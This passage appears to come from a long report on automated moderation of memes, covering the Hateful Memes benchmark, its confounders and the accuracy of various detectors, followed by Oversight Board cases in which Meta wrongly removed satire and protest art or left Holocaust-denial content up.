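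A meme counts as hateful if it attacks people, directly or indirectly, for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacks on terrorist groups do not count, and neither do attacks on celebrities for reasons unrelated to such characteristics, so a detector needs some knowledge of the world.

The dataset's main innovation is the benign confounder, a harmless near-copy of a hateful meme with only the picture or only the words changed. For the skunk meme, the confounders might look like this:

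| Picture | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | "love the way you smell today" | Mean |
| Roses | "love the way you smell today" | Harmless |
| Skunk | "skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless |

A model that reads only the words receives the same input for the skunk meme and the roses meme, so it must give both the same answer and get one of them wrong. A model that looks only at the picture has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

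Running both models and adding up their scores is not enough either. Suppose that f is the score for a picture, g is the score for a sentence, and the detector flags any meme whose total is above a threshold t. The skunk and tumbleweed memes are both mean, but if they swap sentences, the results are merely odd. A perfect detector would therefore need:

- f(skunk) + g(smell) > t
- f(tumbleweed) + g(loved) > t
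- f(skunk) + g(loved) ≤ t
- f(tumbleweed) + g(smell) ≤ t

Adding the first two lines gives a total above 2t. Adding the last two gives the same total but limits it to at most 2t, so no choice of scores can satisfy all four lines, and the detector has to evaluate the picture and words in combination.

### The first detectors and the 2020 competition

In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only as a combination, 10% are hateful in the picture or the words alone, 40% are benign confounders and 10% are other harmless memes. Half are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Kiela and colleagues tested eleven models, including these:

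| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.7% |
| Words only | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and word scores | 63.2% |
| Visual BERT, which processes picture and words together | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

Averaging the scores was hardly better than using the words alone, as the argument about adding scores would suggest. The people in the last row were trained annotators, not experts, and they disagreed with the official label on about 15% of the memes. A detector that agreed with the official labels much more often than they did might be learning the labellers' habits as well as the meaning of the memes.

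Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) announced a competition with $100,000 in prizes. More than 3,000 people entered, according to DrivenData, which ran it. On a new test set, the top five entries had accuracies of 70–75% and AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random hateful meme higher than a random harmless one. The new set was deliberately made difficult by adding confounders that Visual BERT had got wrong, according to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020).

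One prize-winning entry, described in *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (2020), gave its model extra labels for each picture. A Google service identified people and events in the picture, and another classifier predicted the race and gender of each face. Almost half of the hateful memes concern race or ethnicity, which a model can't learn to recognise from a few thousand examples. Such labels could also lead the model to block harmless memes, if it learned to treat the presence of a minority as a sign of hate.

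#### A shortcut through the confounders

The highest reported score came from exploiting how the dataset was built. Zhong (2020), in *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech*, noticed that many memes shared a picture or a sentence with another meme. In some groups of three, one meme had the same picture as the second and the same words as the third. That meme was nearly always the hateful one, because the annotators had made the other two from it. On the development set, labelling it hateful and the other two harmless was about 98% accurate for such groups, which made up about 40% of the memes. For pairs that shared a picture or a sentence, a second rule labelled the meme with the higher hate score hateful and the other harmless.

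Zhong reports that ordinary models with these rules added reached an accuracy of 86.8% and an AUROC of 0.923. The accuracy is higher than the human figure, although the people judged a different test set. Zhong claims first place, but the AUROC is well above the range that DrivenData gives for the official top five. The rules would be of little use on a platform, as Zhong concedes, because a hateful meme does not normally come with two harmless near-copies.

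The confounders may have created another shortcut. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) found that annotators had made most hateful memes harmless by replacing the words with a description of the picture. A model could therefore do well by classifying plain descriptions as harmless, without identifying why the original was an insult.

### How later detectors connect picture and words

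#### Joint encoders

Many later detectors add a layer to CLIP that combines its list of numbers for the picture with its list for the words. Multiplying the numbers is one way to make the result depend on the pairing. If the skunk and the sentence about smell each have the value 1, and the tumbleweed and the sentence about being loved each have the value −1, the product is 1 for both mean memes and −1 for both swapped ones. No choice of values would separate the two groups this way if the numbers were added instead. Real detectors combine hundreds of such numbers and learn their values from examples.

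Accuracy has improved only slowly with this approach. *MemeTAG* (2026) reports 74.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.822 on Hateful Memes, compared with 72.7% and 0.817 for MemeCLIP, an earlier detector. Those scores are about as good as those of the 2020 prizewinners, though the comparison is rough because the competition used its own test set.

#### Retrieval of similar memes

A retrieval system compares a new meme's representation with those of stored, labelled memes and uses the labels of the most similar ones to help judge it. This resembles a match bank but can match memes that differ much more. Moderators can also add examples of a new trend without retraining the model.

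Benign confounders are a particular problem for retrieval, because the closest match to a hateful meme may be a harmless near-copy. Training can reduce the problem by pushing memes with opposite labels apart, even if they look alike. In a comparison in *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), RA-HMD, a retrieval system built on the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 80.8% on Hateful Memes.

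#### Background knowledge before judgement

Xu and colleagues describe their own system, ProKDA, as an imitation of how human annotators train: they study the background, practise on examples and then go over the hard cases. It works as follows:

1. For each training meme, GPT-4o receives the picture, the words, the correct label and the group under attack. It writes one or two Wikipedia searches.
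2. GPT-4o uses the results to explain what the words convey, what the picture conveys and what they mean together.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learns to produce these explanations.
4. It then learns to answer only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a meme is hateful.
5. Finally, it gets extra training on the memes for which the probability of its preferred answer is below 0.6. This training makes the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one.

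ProKDA's accuracy was 83.5% on Hateful Memes, close to the human figure of 84.7%. It also reached 83.1% on MAMI, a collection of memes about women, and 80.3% on PrideMM, which covers the LGBTQ+ movement. Removing parts of the training shows how much each contributes on Hateful Memes:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| Explanations only | 74.7% |
| Yes-or-no answers only | 75.6% |
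| Explanations, then yes-or-no answers | 81.9% |
| Yes-or-no answers, then uncertain cases | 80.4% |
| All three | 83.5% |

The explanations help, but they add only about three points once the model has trained on the uncertain cases. Their benefit also depends on how the model uses them. When the researchers trained it to write an explanation and then a verdict in the same answer, accuracy was 72.0%, lower than with yes-or-no training alone.

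ProKDA looks things up only during training, not when it judges a new meme, so it could miss a reference to last week's news. Its explanations are answers to a separate question, so they may not reflect how it reached its verdict. But human raters found them more informative than the untrained model's explanations, scoring them 3.94 out of 5 compared with 2.35.

ProKDA's remaining errors are mostly on memes whose target is only implied. It missed one in which two people make "vegetable soup" in a kitchen, where "vegetable" is an insult to the people shown, who have intellectual disabilities. Xu and colleagues do not give separate rates for misses and false alarms, so it is unclear whether a platform using ProKDA would mainly block harmless memes or let harmful ones through.

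### Whether the surrounding post helps

People usually see a meme inside a post, and the post can change its meaning. Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) built the M3 dataset in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* to test whether models can use this context. It has 2,455 memes with their posts: 1,400 from 4chan's politics board, 526 from X and 529 from the Chinese network Weibo. Three AI models proposed labels, people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, and three graduates then voted on the results. 1,318 memes are labelled hateful and 1,137 normal.

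Eight models judged each meme twice, once alone and once with its post. Adding the post raised overall accuracy for only two of them. The error rates below, calculated from the precision and recall that Xing and colleagues report, show what changed for six of the eight models.

| | Hateful memes missed: alone | With post | Harmless memes flagged: alone | With post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 11% | 6% | 20% |
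| Gemini 3 | 58% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 42% | 37% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 13% | 9% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9% | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 39% | 24% | 9% |

For the first four models, the post had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a meme. GPT-4o's misses nearly halved, but its false alarms more than tripled, which would be a bad trade on a platform where nearly everything is harmless. The smallest Qwen model had more misses and fewer false alarms, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had more of both.

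Most models did no worse when they judged the meme without the post. This is disappointing because the models that proposed the labels had received the posts, so the correct answer may depend on them. The posts may not have helped because many come from a board full of slurs, and an offensive post can make a harmless meme look hateful.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest accuracy on memes alone, at 90.3%, but it was one of the three models that proposed the labels, which probably inflated its score. Results varied by platform. When given the posts as well, Gemini 3 caught 71% of the hateful memes from 4chan but only 17% of those from Weibo, where it raised no false alarms. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Google has since replaced Gemini 3, so newer models may use the posts better.

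### Rudeness and intolerance

The single label "hateful" can conflate a meme's tone with its content. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,030 Hateful Memes items with a separate label for each. A meme is uncivil if its tone is rude or dismissive, and intolerant if its content threatens democracy or pluralism, for example by stereotyping a group to discredit it.

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
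|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

A filter that relied on tone would overblock the 13% that are merely rude and underblock the 6% that are politely intolerant.

The original label matches intolerance in 89% of cases. The main exception is political intolerance, where only 35% of the 63 memes are labeled "hateful", compared with 92% of the racist memes. This is because the dataset's definition of hate does not include political opinion among the protected characteristics. A high score on Hateful Memes is therefore little evidence that a detector would catch a meme calling for the elimination of political opponents.

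Herrmann and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 without special training and two open models that they had trained on the memes. They report both kinds of error:

| | Label | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 16% | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
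| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |

LLaVA missed three-quarters of the hateful memes but was still 73% accurate, because only about 35% of the memes were hateful. GPT-5.1 was 80% accurate. It missed far fewer hateful memes but wrongly flagged many more that weren't hateful.

The open models missed fewer harmful memes when they trained on the new labels. Herrmann and colleagues credit the more detailed labels, but they counted each model's errors against the labels it trained on, so the test changed along with the training. The models may also have become more likely to flag memes, harmful or not. Accuracy on the original hatefulness label is better evidence that the new labels helped. It rose from 77% to 82% when Qwen trained on the old and new labels together.

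### Recognising both halves and missing the insult

When a detector misses a hateful meme, it may have misread the picture, lacked some background knowledge or failed to combine the picture with the words. Saha and colleagues designed a test called MuPHI to isolate this last failure. It has 1,630 memes, 659 harmful and 971 benign, and covers fraud, physical harm and pornography as well as hate. The researchers generated the pictures with AI, printed captions on them and left out memes that depend on niche cultural knowledge. Many of the harmful memes have a benign partner with the same picture and a different caption.

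In one meme, $100 bills emerge from a small machine above the words "look like a million bucks". A model correctly described the machine and the bills and explained the idiom, but it did not connect the idiom with printing money and concluded that the meme was benign.

This was typical of the six open models whose reasoning the researchers examined on 96 memes. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the explanations. At least 87.5% adequately described the picture and the words, but only 52% to 76%, depending on the model and the prompt, adequately identified why the combination was harmful.

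Some of the "correct" answers are debatable. The money meme is labeled as promoting counterfeiting, but many people would see it as a harmless pun, and a platform that removed it might well be overblocking. A model that calls such a meme benign may interpret the joke correctly but apply a different standard of harm.

The researchers also asked models to describe the picture and the words separately before combining them. Scores here are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign memes.

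| | MuPHI: plain question | MuPHI: separate descriptions | Hateful Memes: plain question | Hateful Memes: separate descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 48.8 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

The separate descriptions greatly helped the open models on MuPHI, mainly because those models had been flagging too many benign memes. On Hateful Memes, the effect was inconsistent. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them on both datasets, since it was already good at recognising benign memes. Saha and colleagues do not give separate error rates for this test.

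Open models don't always err in the same direction. Those in MuPHI, which had no special training, flagged too many memes, while those that Herrmann and colleagues trained on Hateful Memes flagged too few. One likely reason is that only about 36% of the Hateful Memes training examples are hateful, so a model learns that "harmless" is usually the right answer.

### Whether high scores show understanding

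A detector that can identify why a meme is hateful should change its classification when a new picture or caption makes the meme harmless, such as when roses replace a skunk. Saha and colleagues measured how often models correctly classified both memes in pairs that differ in this way. The best rate was 35% on 457 MuPHI pairs, where the words change, and 25% on 1,050 Hateful Memes pairs, where the picture changes. Tossing a coin for each meme would get both right 25% of the time. Overall accuracy can hide this failure, because a model that gives both memes the same label is still right about one of them.

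Another test of understanding is whether a detector still works on memes from a different source. The table gives macro-F1 for detectors trained on one collection and tested on that collection and three others. Harm-C contains memes about COVID-19, and Harm-P contains political memes. RGCL is a retrieval-based system, and ProCap uses a vision-language model to describe the picture for a text classifier.

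| Detector | Training collection | Score on the same collection | Average on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGCL | MuPHI | 90.2 | 37.7 |
| RGCL | Harm-P | 89.5 | 39.4 |
| ProCap | Harm-C | 80.8 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MuPHI | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hateful Memes | 62.1 | 64.2 |

Part of the drop is expected, because the collections differ in their definitions of harm. A false claim about vaccines might count as harmful in one and irrelevant in another. But some scores are worse than guessing, which suggests that the detectors had learned patterns specific to the collection they were trained on. In MuPHI, for example, the benign captions are uplifting phrases written by an AI model, so a detector could score well by recognising a cheerful tone.

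Reused material can have a similar effect. If the same politician or historical event appears in both the training and test memes, a detector can learn to associate it with the label "hateful". The pictures in Hateful Memes are less prone to this than those in most collections, because the annotators replaced the original templates with stock photographs. The wording still comes from real memes, however, and the same jokes and references recur. Using stock photographs also makes the dataset a poor test of whether a detector can interpret familiar templates.

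Saha and colleagues tried to train models to understand memes directly. Their method, CHIL, rewards a model for connecting the picture with the words in its reasoning as well as for reaching the right verdict. When the training memes came from MuPHI, Harm-C or Harm-P, CHIL improved all 27 scores on collections the model had not trained on, by an average of 2.5 points over ordinary training on the same data. When they came from Hateful Memes, the most popular benchmark, CHIL raised scores on that benchmark by an average of 8.9 points but lowered seven of the nine scores on other collections.

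The researchers suspect inconsistent labels are to blame. Zhong noted that the organisers changed about 10% of the labels between the two phases of the 2020 competition, and people in different countries may label the same meme differently. When ProKDA and RA-HMD differ by less than three points, some of the difference may come from how well each has learned these inconsistencies.

The test memes may also have been in the models' original training data. Facebook AI restricted the Hateful Memes dataset to researchers who accept its terms, but it has circulated since 2020, and the companies behind the largest models do not publish full lists of their training data. The scores show little sign of memorisation. Without special training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets only 63% of Hateful Memes right, and GPT-5.5 does worse on Hateful Memes than on the much newer MuPHI. This is weak evidence, since MuPHI may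 be easier. A more reliable test would use memes that appeared after a model's training ended, pair each with a newly made confounder, and give credit only when the model classifies both correctly.

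## Satire and protest art removed as the thing they attack

The skunk meme combines two harmless parts into an insult. Satire and protest art often do the reverse, using a hateful phrase or a violent scene in a work that condemns it. A detector that recognises the phrase or scene but misses the condemnation may flag the work as hate or violence.

### Using a hateful image and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. Someone who writes that a minority are vermin uses the word to insult people. A historian who writes that a party's posters called them "vermin" only mentions it. Similarly, a party member who puts up a caricature of the minority as rats is using the picture, while a newspaper that reprints it in an article about the party's propaganda is mentioning it. Satire is harder to classify because satirists often pretend to hold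 the view they are attacking.

Writers can use quotation marks to show that they are mentioning words rather than using them as their own, but pictures have no standard equivalent. Artists might signal the difference with a caption, a flag or an absurd exaggeration, or they might not signal it.

A classifier's training data may also include few posts that condemn hateful language. Suppose the data contain 100 posts with a certain hateful phrase, of which 90 use it and 10 condemn it. If the classifier relies on the phrase alone, the most accurate score it can give all 100 is about 0.9. To separate the 10, it needs a pattern they share, but each may condemn the phrase in a different way. A match bank can't distinguish a post that uses a hateful picture from one that condemns it, since copies of the picture have the same fingerprint whoever posts them.

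Much of the public evidence about such removals comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Because the Board chooses its own cases, they don't show how often satire is removed. But they describe in unusual detail how some removals happened, and software did not cause all of them.

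### The "two buttons" meme

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a popular cartoon in which a sweating character can't decide which of two red buttons to press. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

In the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* (2021), a user in Sri Lanka reported the comment and two moderators reviewed it. The Board describes no automation. One moderator thought the comment broke the hate speech rule, and the other chose the rule on cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the cruel and insensitive content rule, then switched to the hate speech rule on appeal without telling the user.

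Facebook argued that the second button called all Armenians criminals. Its rules allowed people to repeat hate speech to condemn it, but only if they made their intention clear. The company thought the sweating character might be condemning or embracing the statements.

A majority of the Board disagreed. People normally use this meme to expose a contradiction, and the two statements contradict each other, since nobody can have deserved a genocide that never happened. The flag shows that the meme mocks the Turkish government. A minority thought that the user might agree with the statements. In their view, satire can be ambiguous, but it must be clear whether it attacks the government or the Armenians. The majority's decision required Facebook to restore the comment.

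To reach the majority's conclusion, a detector would have to account for how this meme works. The Hateful Memes dataset does not test this because it uses stock photographs.

### The wampum belt

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work in which woven shells form images. The artist was responding to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quotes the army officer who founded the first federal Indian boarding school in the United States. The artist explained each image in the accompanying text and wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

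Software played a part this time, according to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt*. One classifier gave the post a fairly low confidence score for hate speech, and another predicted that many people would see it. Because widely seen hate speech can do more harm, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal.

The Board does not explain how Meta combines the two predictions, but one simple method would be to multiply them. A post with a 20% chance of being hateful and 4,000 expected views would score 800. A post with a 90% chance and 50 expected views would score 45, so the first would go to a reviewer sooner. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it makes popular protest art more likely to face review, and therefore a reviewer's mistake. The belt had more than 4,000 views, and nobody had reported it.

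The Board called the post "unambiguously not hate speech", and Meta agreed. Meta could not explain why two moderators had made the same mistake, because moderators do not record their reasons. Both worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about the schools, but Meta said they did not need to know the history because the artist had stated the post's purpose.

Meta had never studied how often it wrongly removed art. Its reviewers marked posts as violating or not, without noting when an exception applied, so staff would have had to assemble a sample by hand to study these errors. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it barely reflects mistakes on rare kinds of posts. If posts that quote hate to condemn it made up 1% of all reviewed posts, and reviewers got half of them wrong, those mistakes would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

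### The Colombian police cartoon

In both of these cases, people misjudged a single post. In the Colombian case, software applied one mistaken judgement to every copy of a picture that it found.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police. It shows three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person who lies bleeding on the ground beside a book and a pencil. The words on the crest include "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

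The comment stayed up for 16 months, with three views and no reports. Then, in January 2022, Meta's software matched its picture with an entry in a match bank for criminal organisations and removed the comment. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had added the picture to the bank by mistake. Meta says two reviewers must agree before a picture enters such a bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

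The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason from supporting a dangerous organisation to inciting violence. It later admitted both reasons were wrong.

Other users had posted the same cartoon and had it removed in the same way. In all, users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%). But each successful appeal restored only one copy. The cartoon's entry stayed in the bank, so the software could go on removing other copies.

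Meta's system for detecting entries with many successful appeals alerted the company's engineers around the time of the removal, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta only then took the entry out of the bank, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties. The company calculated how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number.

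The user whose case reached the Board appears to have been one of the five who lost their appeals to Meta. Users who win have little reason to take their case to the Board, so if Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the wrong entry might have lasted even longer.

#### Why a better classifier would not have helped

The matching software recognised the picture correctly every time, but a person had labelled it wrongly. Training a classifier on more cartoons would therefore not have prevented these removals.

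Classifier errors are also harder to notice than wrong entries in a match bank. A classifier that confuses political cartoons with extremist propaganda might flag hundreds of different cartoons, with only one or two appeals against each. A wrong entry in a match bank affects every copy of one picture, so the appeals all concern that picture, and deleting the entry corrects the error.

#### What Meta says it changed

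The Board recommended that Meta recheck entries with many successful appeals, set time limits for correcting them and publish error rates for each policy. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes several measures:

- Some teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a picture after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones is also high enough. Meta expected more teams to adopt it.
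- Staff who find a harmless picture in an enforcement bank can move it to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies.
- For some established banks, teams pick out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review.
- Some teams were building a tool to distinguish technical mistakes from human ones, and Meta was testing a way to look for patterns in the errors.

The circuit breaker is probably the most useful of these. Suppose it trips after five successful appeals in a row, and reviewers normally reverse 10% of removals based on a correct entry. If the appeals are independent, the chance that the first five against a correct entry all succeed is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With a 98% success rate, appeals over the Colombian cartoon would have had about a 90% chance of tripping the breaker at the fifth appeal.

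The other measures are less reassuring. Nobody acted on an alert raised in 2022, and the 48-hour target covers only selecting entries for possible review, not correcting them. Meta also declined to publish error rates by policy, saying they would give an incomplete picture of a system with many parts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether wrong entries have become rarer or whether Meta now corrects them faster.

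### A Taliban cartoon and a film parody

In August 2023, a professional cartoonist from the Netherlands posted a drawing of three Taliban men sitting on a car crusher, with a group of distressed women beneath it. One of the men presses a button to lower the machine, which is connected to an "oppress-o-meter". The caption mentions two years of Taliban rule and includes the hashtag "#oppression".

Meta removed a cartoon about the Taliban's oppression of women under its rule on dangerous individuals and organisations, although that rule allows people to condemn such groups. It restored the post after the Oversight Board asked about it. The Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women* does not say whether software or a person made the mistake. Either could have recognised the Taliban and missed the criticism. The Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) describes a similar error, in which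 Meta removed under the same rule an invented social media thread that mocked Elon Musk.

In 2024, a Facebook user altered the poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber* to show US presidential candidate Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz. As on the original poster, the two figures grab each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the image as bullying, under a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". The Oversight Board's *Summary Decision on Satirical Harris-Walz Image* does not describe any role for automation in this case either.

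In this case the user was clearly ridiculing the two politicians, and the mistake was about what the image showed. Meta's *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) explains that the image was not sexualised, and the company told the Board that pinching a nipple through clothing does not count as sexual activity. The Oversight Board gave the broader reason that the image was an ordinary, instantly recognisable satire of prominent politicians. Under Meta's narrower reasoning, a slightly ruder parody might stay down even if the satire were obvious.

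### A protest poem in eight images

One case shows how a moderation system can prevent its own reviewers from seeing evidence of a post's stance. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel of eight text-only images that viewers swipe through. The poem criticised the government and people who would not protest against it, and the second image included two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women.

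Meta's software flagged the second image and sent it to a reviewer, who could not see the other seven. The reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the decision. The software had not flagged the fourth image, which repeated one of the slurs, so for a time the poem was online without its second part but still contained that slur.

In *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, the Oversight Board found that the user had used the slurs to criticise the government and people's indifference, not to attack anyone. It concluded that a reviewer who had only one image could hardly have reached the right decision.

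Showing reviewers all eight images might not have been enough. Meta told the Board that it does not ask ordinary reviewers to "infer intent or guess at what someone 'is really saying'", because this would invite bias. They may consider intent only when it is clear from the content itself, for example when somebody writes that they denounce a slur. The worry is reasonable, since two reviewers may guess differently about the same joke. But the rule works worst for poets and satirists, who rarely state their intent outright.

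The Board recommended letting reviewers see the whole carousel. Meta's *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) states that the company was still assessing this recommendation in November 2025. Meta was concerned that longer reviews would create a backlog, and had not decided whether to show the whole carousel in all reviews or only in those known to need more context.

Similar cases continued in 2026. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists five posts that Meta removed although the slurs in them were self-referential or positive. The Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* concerns two removals of violent videos that people had posted to raise awareness.

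### Meta's treatment of satire

Facebook dropped the exception for humour from its hate speech rules after a civil rights audit in 2020, saying it could not define what people find funny in a way that moderators could apply to huge numbers of posts. It kept a narrower exception for satire, meaning irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity intended to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions. But the public rules did not mention this exception, so the person who posted the "two buttons" meme could not have known about it.

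After that case, Meta promised to mention satire in its public rules and to finish a framework for judging it. The company had consulted comedians, journalists and academics, among others, who told it that intent is crucial but hard to assess. They also said true satire does not "punch down", and merely derogatory content is not satire. Meta planned to give the framework to its regional and specialist teams, but said it could not immediately extend it to ordinary moderators. A satirical post could therefore still be removed before anyone trained to recognise satire had looked at it.

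Meta later reported that it had carried out the Board's recommendation on satire, but it had published nothing to demonstrate this by October 2024, when the Board decided the Harris-Walz case. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes a related commitment to let people state in an appeal that their post falls under an exception.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Fewer errors could help satire, since human reviewers made the final mistake over the meme, the belt and the poem. But these figures are averages, which, as with the belt, can hide a high error rate on a rare kind of post.

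The No Kings case concerned an account that Meta wrongly suspended during a day of protest in October 2026, not a misread image. The Oversight Board (2026) also cited the Harris-Walz parody in its statement on the case, and wrote that automated tools "must take language, nuance and political context into account".

### When satire is an excuse

One reply to these cases is that people who post hate also claim to be joking. Somebody who shares the rat caricature can say it makes fun of racists. Participants in the consultation on satire took this seriously, and Meta acknowledged that humour can be an effective way to spread hateful ideas. Meta has also wrongly left up hateful content, including an image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil that stayed up until the Board raised it in 2026. Accepting every claim of satire would therefore let through a lot of cruelty, but rejecting them all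 would remove work like the wampum belt.

A moderator can look for evidence of stance in the caption, the author, the target and the audience. The cases differ in how much of it was available:

| | Caption or other words | Author | Target | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | "Thinking face" emoji | Not described | Turkish government | Readers of a secular page about religion |
| Wampum belt | Detailed explanation | Indigenous artist | Residential schools | Comments showed that readers understood |
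| Colombian cartoon | Mock police motto | Not described | Police | Three views, no reactions |
| Taliban cartoon | "#oppression" | Professional cartoonist | Taliban | Not described |
| Harris-Walz parody | Rude emojis | Not described | Two candidates | Not described |
| Argentine poem | The other seven images | Not described | Government and the apathetic | About 1,000 likes |

A caption is the easiest evidence to fake, since anyone can add "posted to raise awareness" to a racist cartoon. Meta warned moderators in its guidance that a clear statement of intent is not always enough. The artist's text about the belt was convincing because it described each scene in detail from the victims' side, which an admirer of the schools would be unlikely to do. Requiring such explanations would also weaken satire, as the majority noted in the "two buttons" case.

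An author's record is harder to fake. Someone who has published political cartoons for years probably intends their next post as one too. But relying on reputation favours professionals over people like the Colombian commenter. It could also tempt a platform to guess users' ethnicity or sexuality to decide who may repeat a slur.

The target is usually the best evidence, because it is part of the work. A moderator can ask who looks cruel or foolish to a viewer who gets the joke. In the Taliban cartoon, it is the men operating the crusher. The rat caricature ridicules only the minority, so nothing in it supports the claim that it mocks racists. Identifying the target can still require background knowledge, and the Board's members disagreed about the target of the "two buttons" meme even after studying it at length. A picture can also have two targets. If it attacks a politician with a racist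 stereotype, the fact that the politician is a legitimate target does not excuse the stereotype.

Audience reactions can confirm an interpretation, but a check at upload happens before anyone has reacted, and the Colombian cartoon still had no reactions after 16 months. Reactions can also mislead, since extremists may applaud a parody they have taken literally. Giving a model more context does not necessarily help either, as Xing and colleagues found when they added the surrounding posts to memes.

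If the evidence remains unclear, the outcome depends on the platform's default. Under Meta's rules at the time of the "two buttons" and wampum belt cases, it could remove a post whose intention was unclear, so satirists had to make their intent clear. The minority in the "two buttons" case accepted this requirement because of the harm the statements could do to Armenians. The majority did not think people should have to declare their intent, and saw no evidence that this meme increased the risk of discrimination or violence. A platform could reasonably set different defaults for different pictures. When the intent is unclear, it could leave up a picture that plausibly targets a government and remove one whose only visible target is a minority group.

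## Hate and cruelty missed in cartoon or concealed form

Users also claim satire in defense of hateful posts that moderation failed to remove. In September 2020, an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted a meme of Squidward, a character from the children's television series *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The speech bubble, headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust", repeated common claims of Holocaust deniers, including that population figures rule out six million Jewish deaths and that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. The user later told the Oversight Board that the post parodied the "alt-right". The Board found that the post had none of the exaggeration typical of satire, and the user had answered critics in the comments by calling the claims "real history".

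### Six reports about Squidward

Users reported the meme six times, and Meta left it up every time, according to the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024). Meta introduced an explicit ban on Holocaust denial on 12 October 2020, about a month after the meme was posted.

| | Software | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Four reports before the ban | Left the post up three times | Left it up once |
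| Two reports after the ban | Closed one automatically | Left it up once, in May 2023 |
| Appeal in May 2023 | Closed it automatically | Did not see it |

The automatic closures came from a policy that Meta adopted early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when fewer reviewers were at work. Software closed many reports without human review and kept open those that seemed high-risk. The policy was still in place in May 2023. It explains why the report after the ban and the appeal were closed, and the use of Squidward probably had little effect on either closure. The software might have rated a cartoon as low-risk, but the Board does not list the criteria for closing reports.

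The rules explain some of the earlier failures. Meta says that before it banned Holocaust denial, it would have removed such posts only if they broke another rule, but the Board says an older rule against mocking the victims of hate crimes already covered this meme.

The reviewer who looked at the post in May 2023 wrongly left it up. The cartoon may have made the post seem like a joke, but the false claims were in plain English, and the reviewer may not have known the rule or the history. Meta's reviewers do not record their reasons, so the cause of the mistake is unknown.

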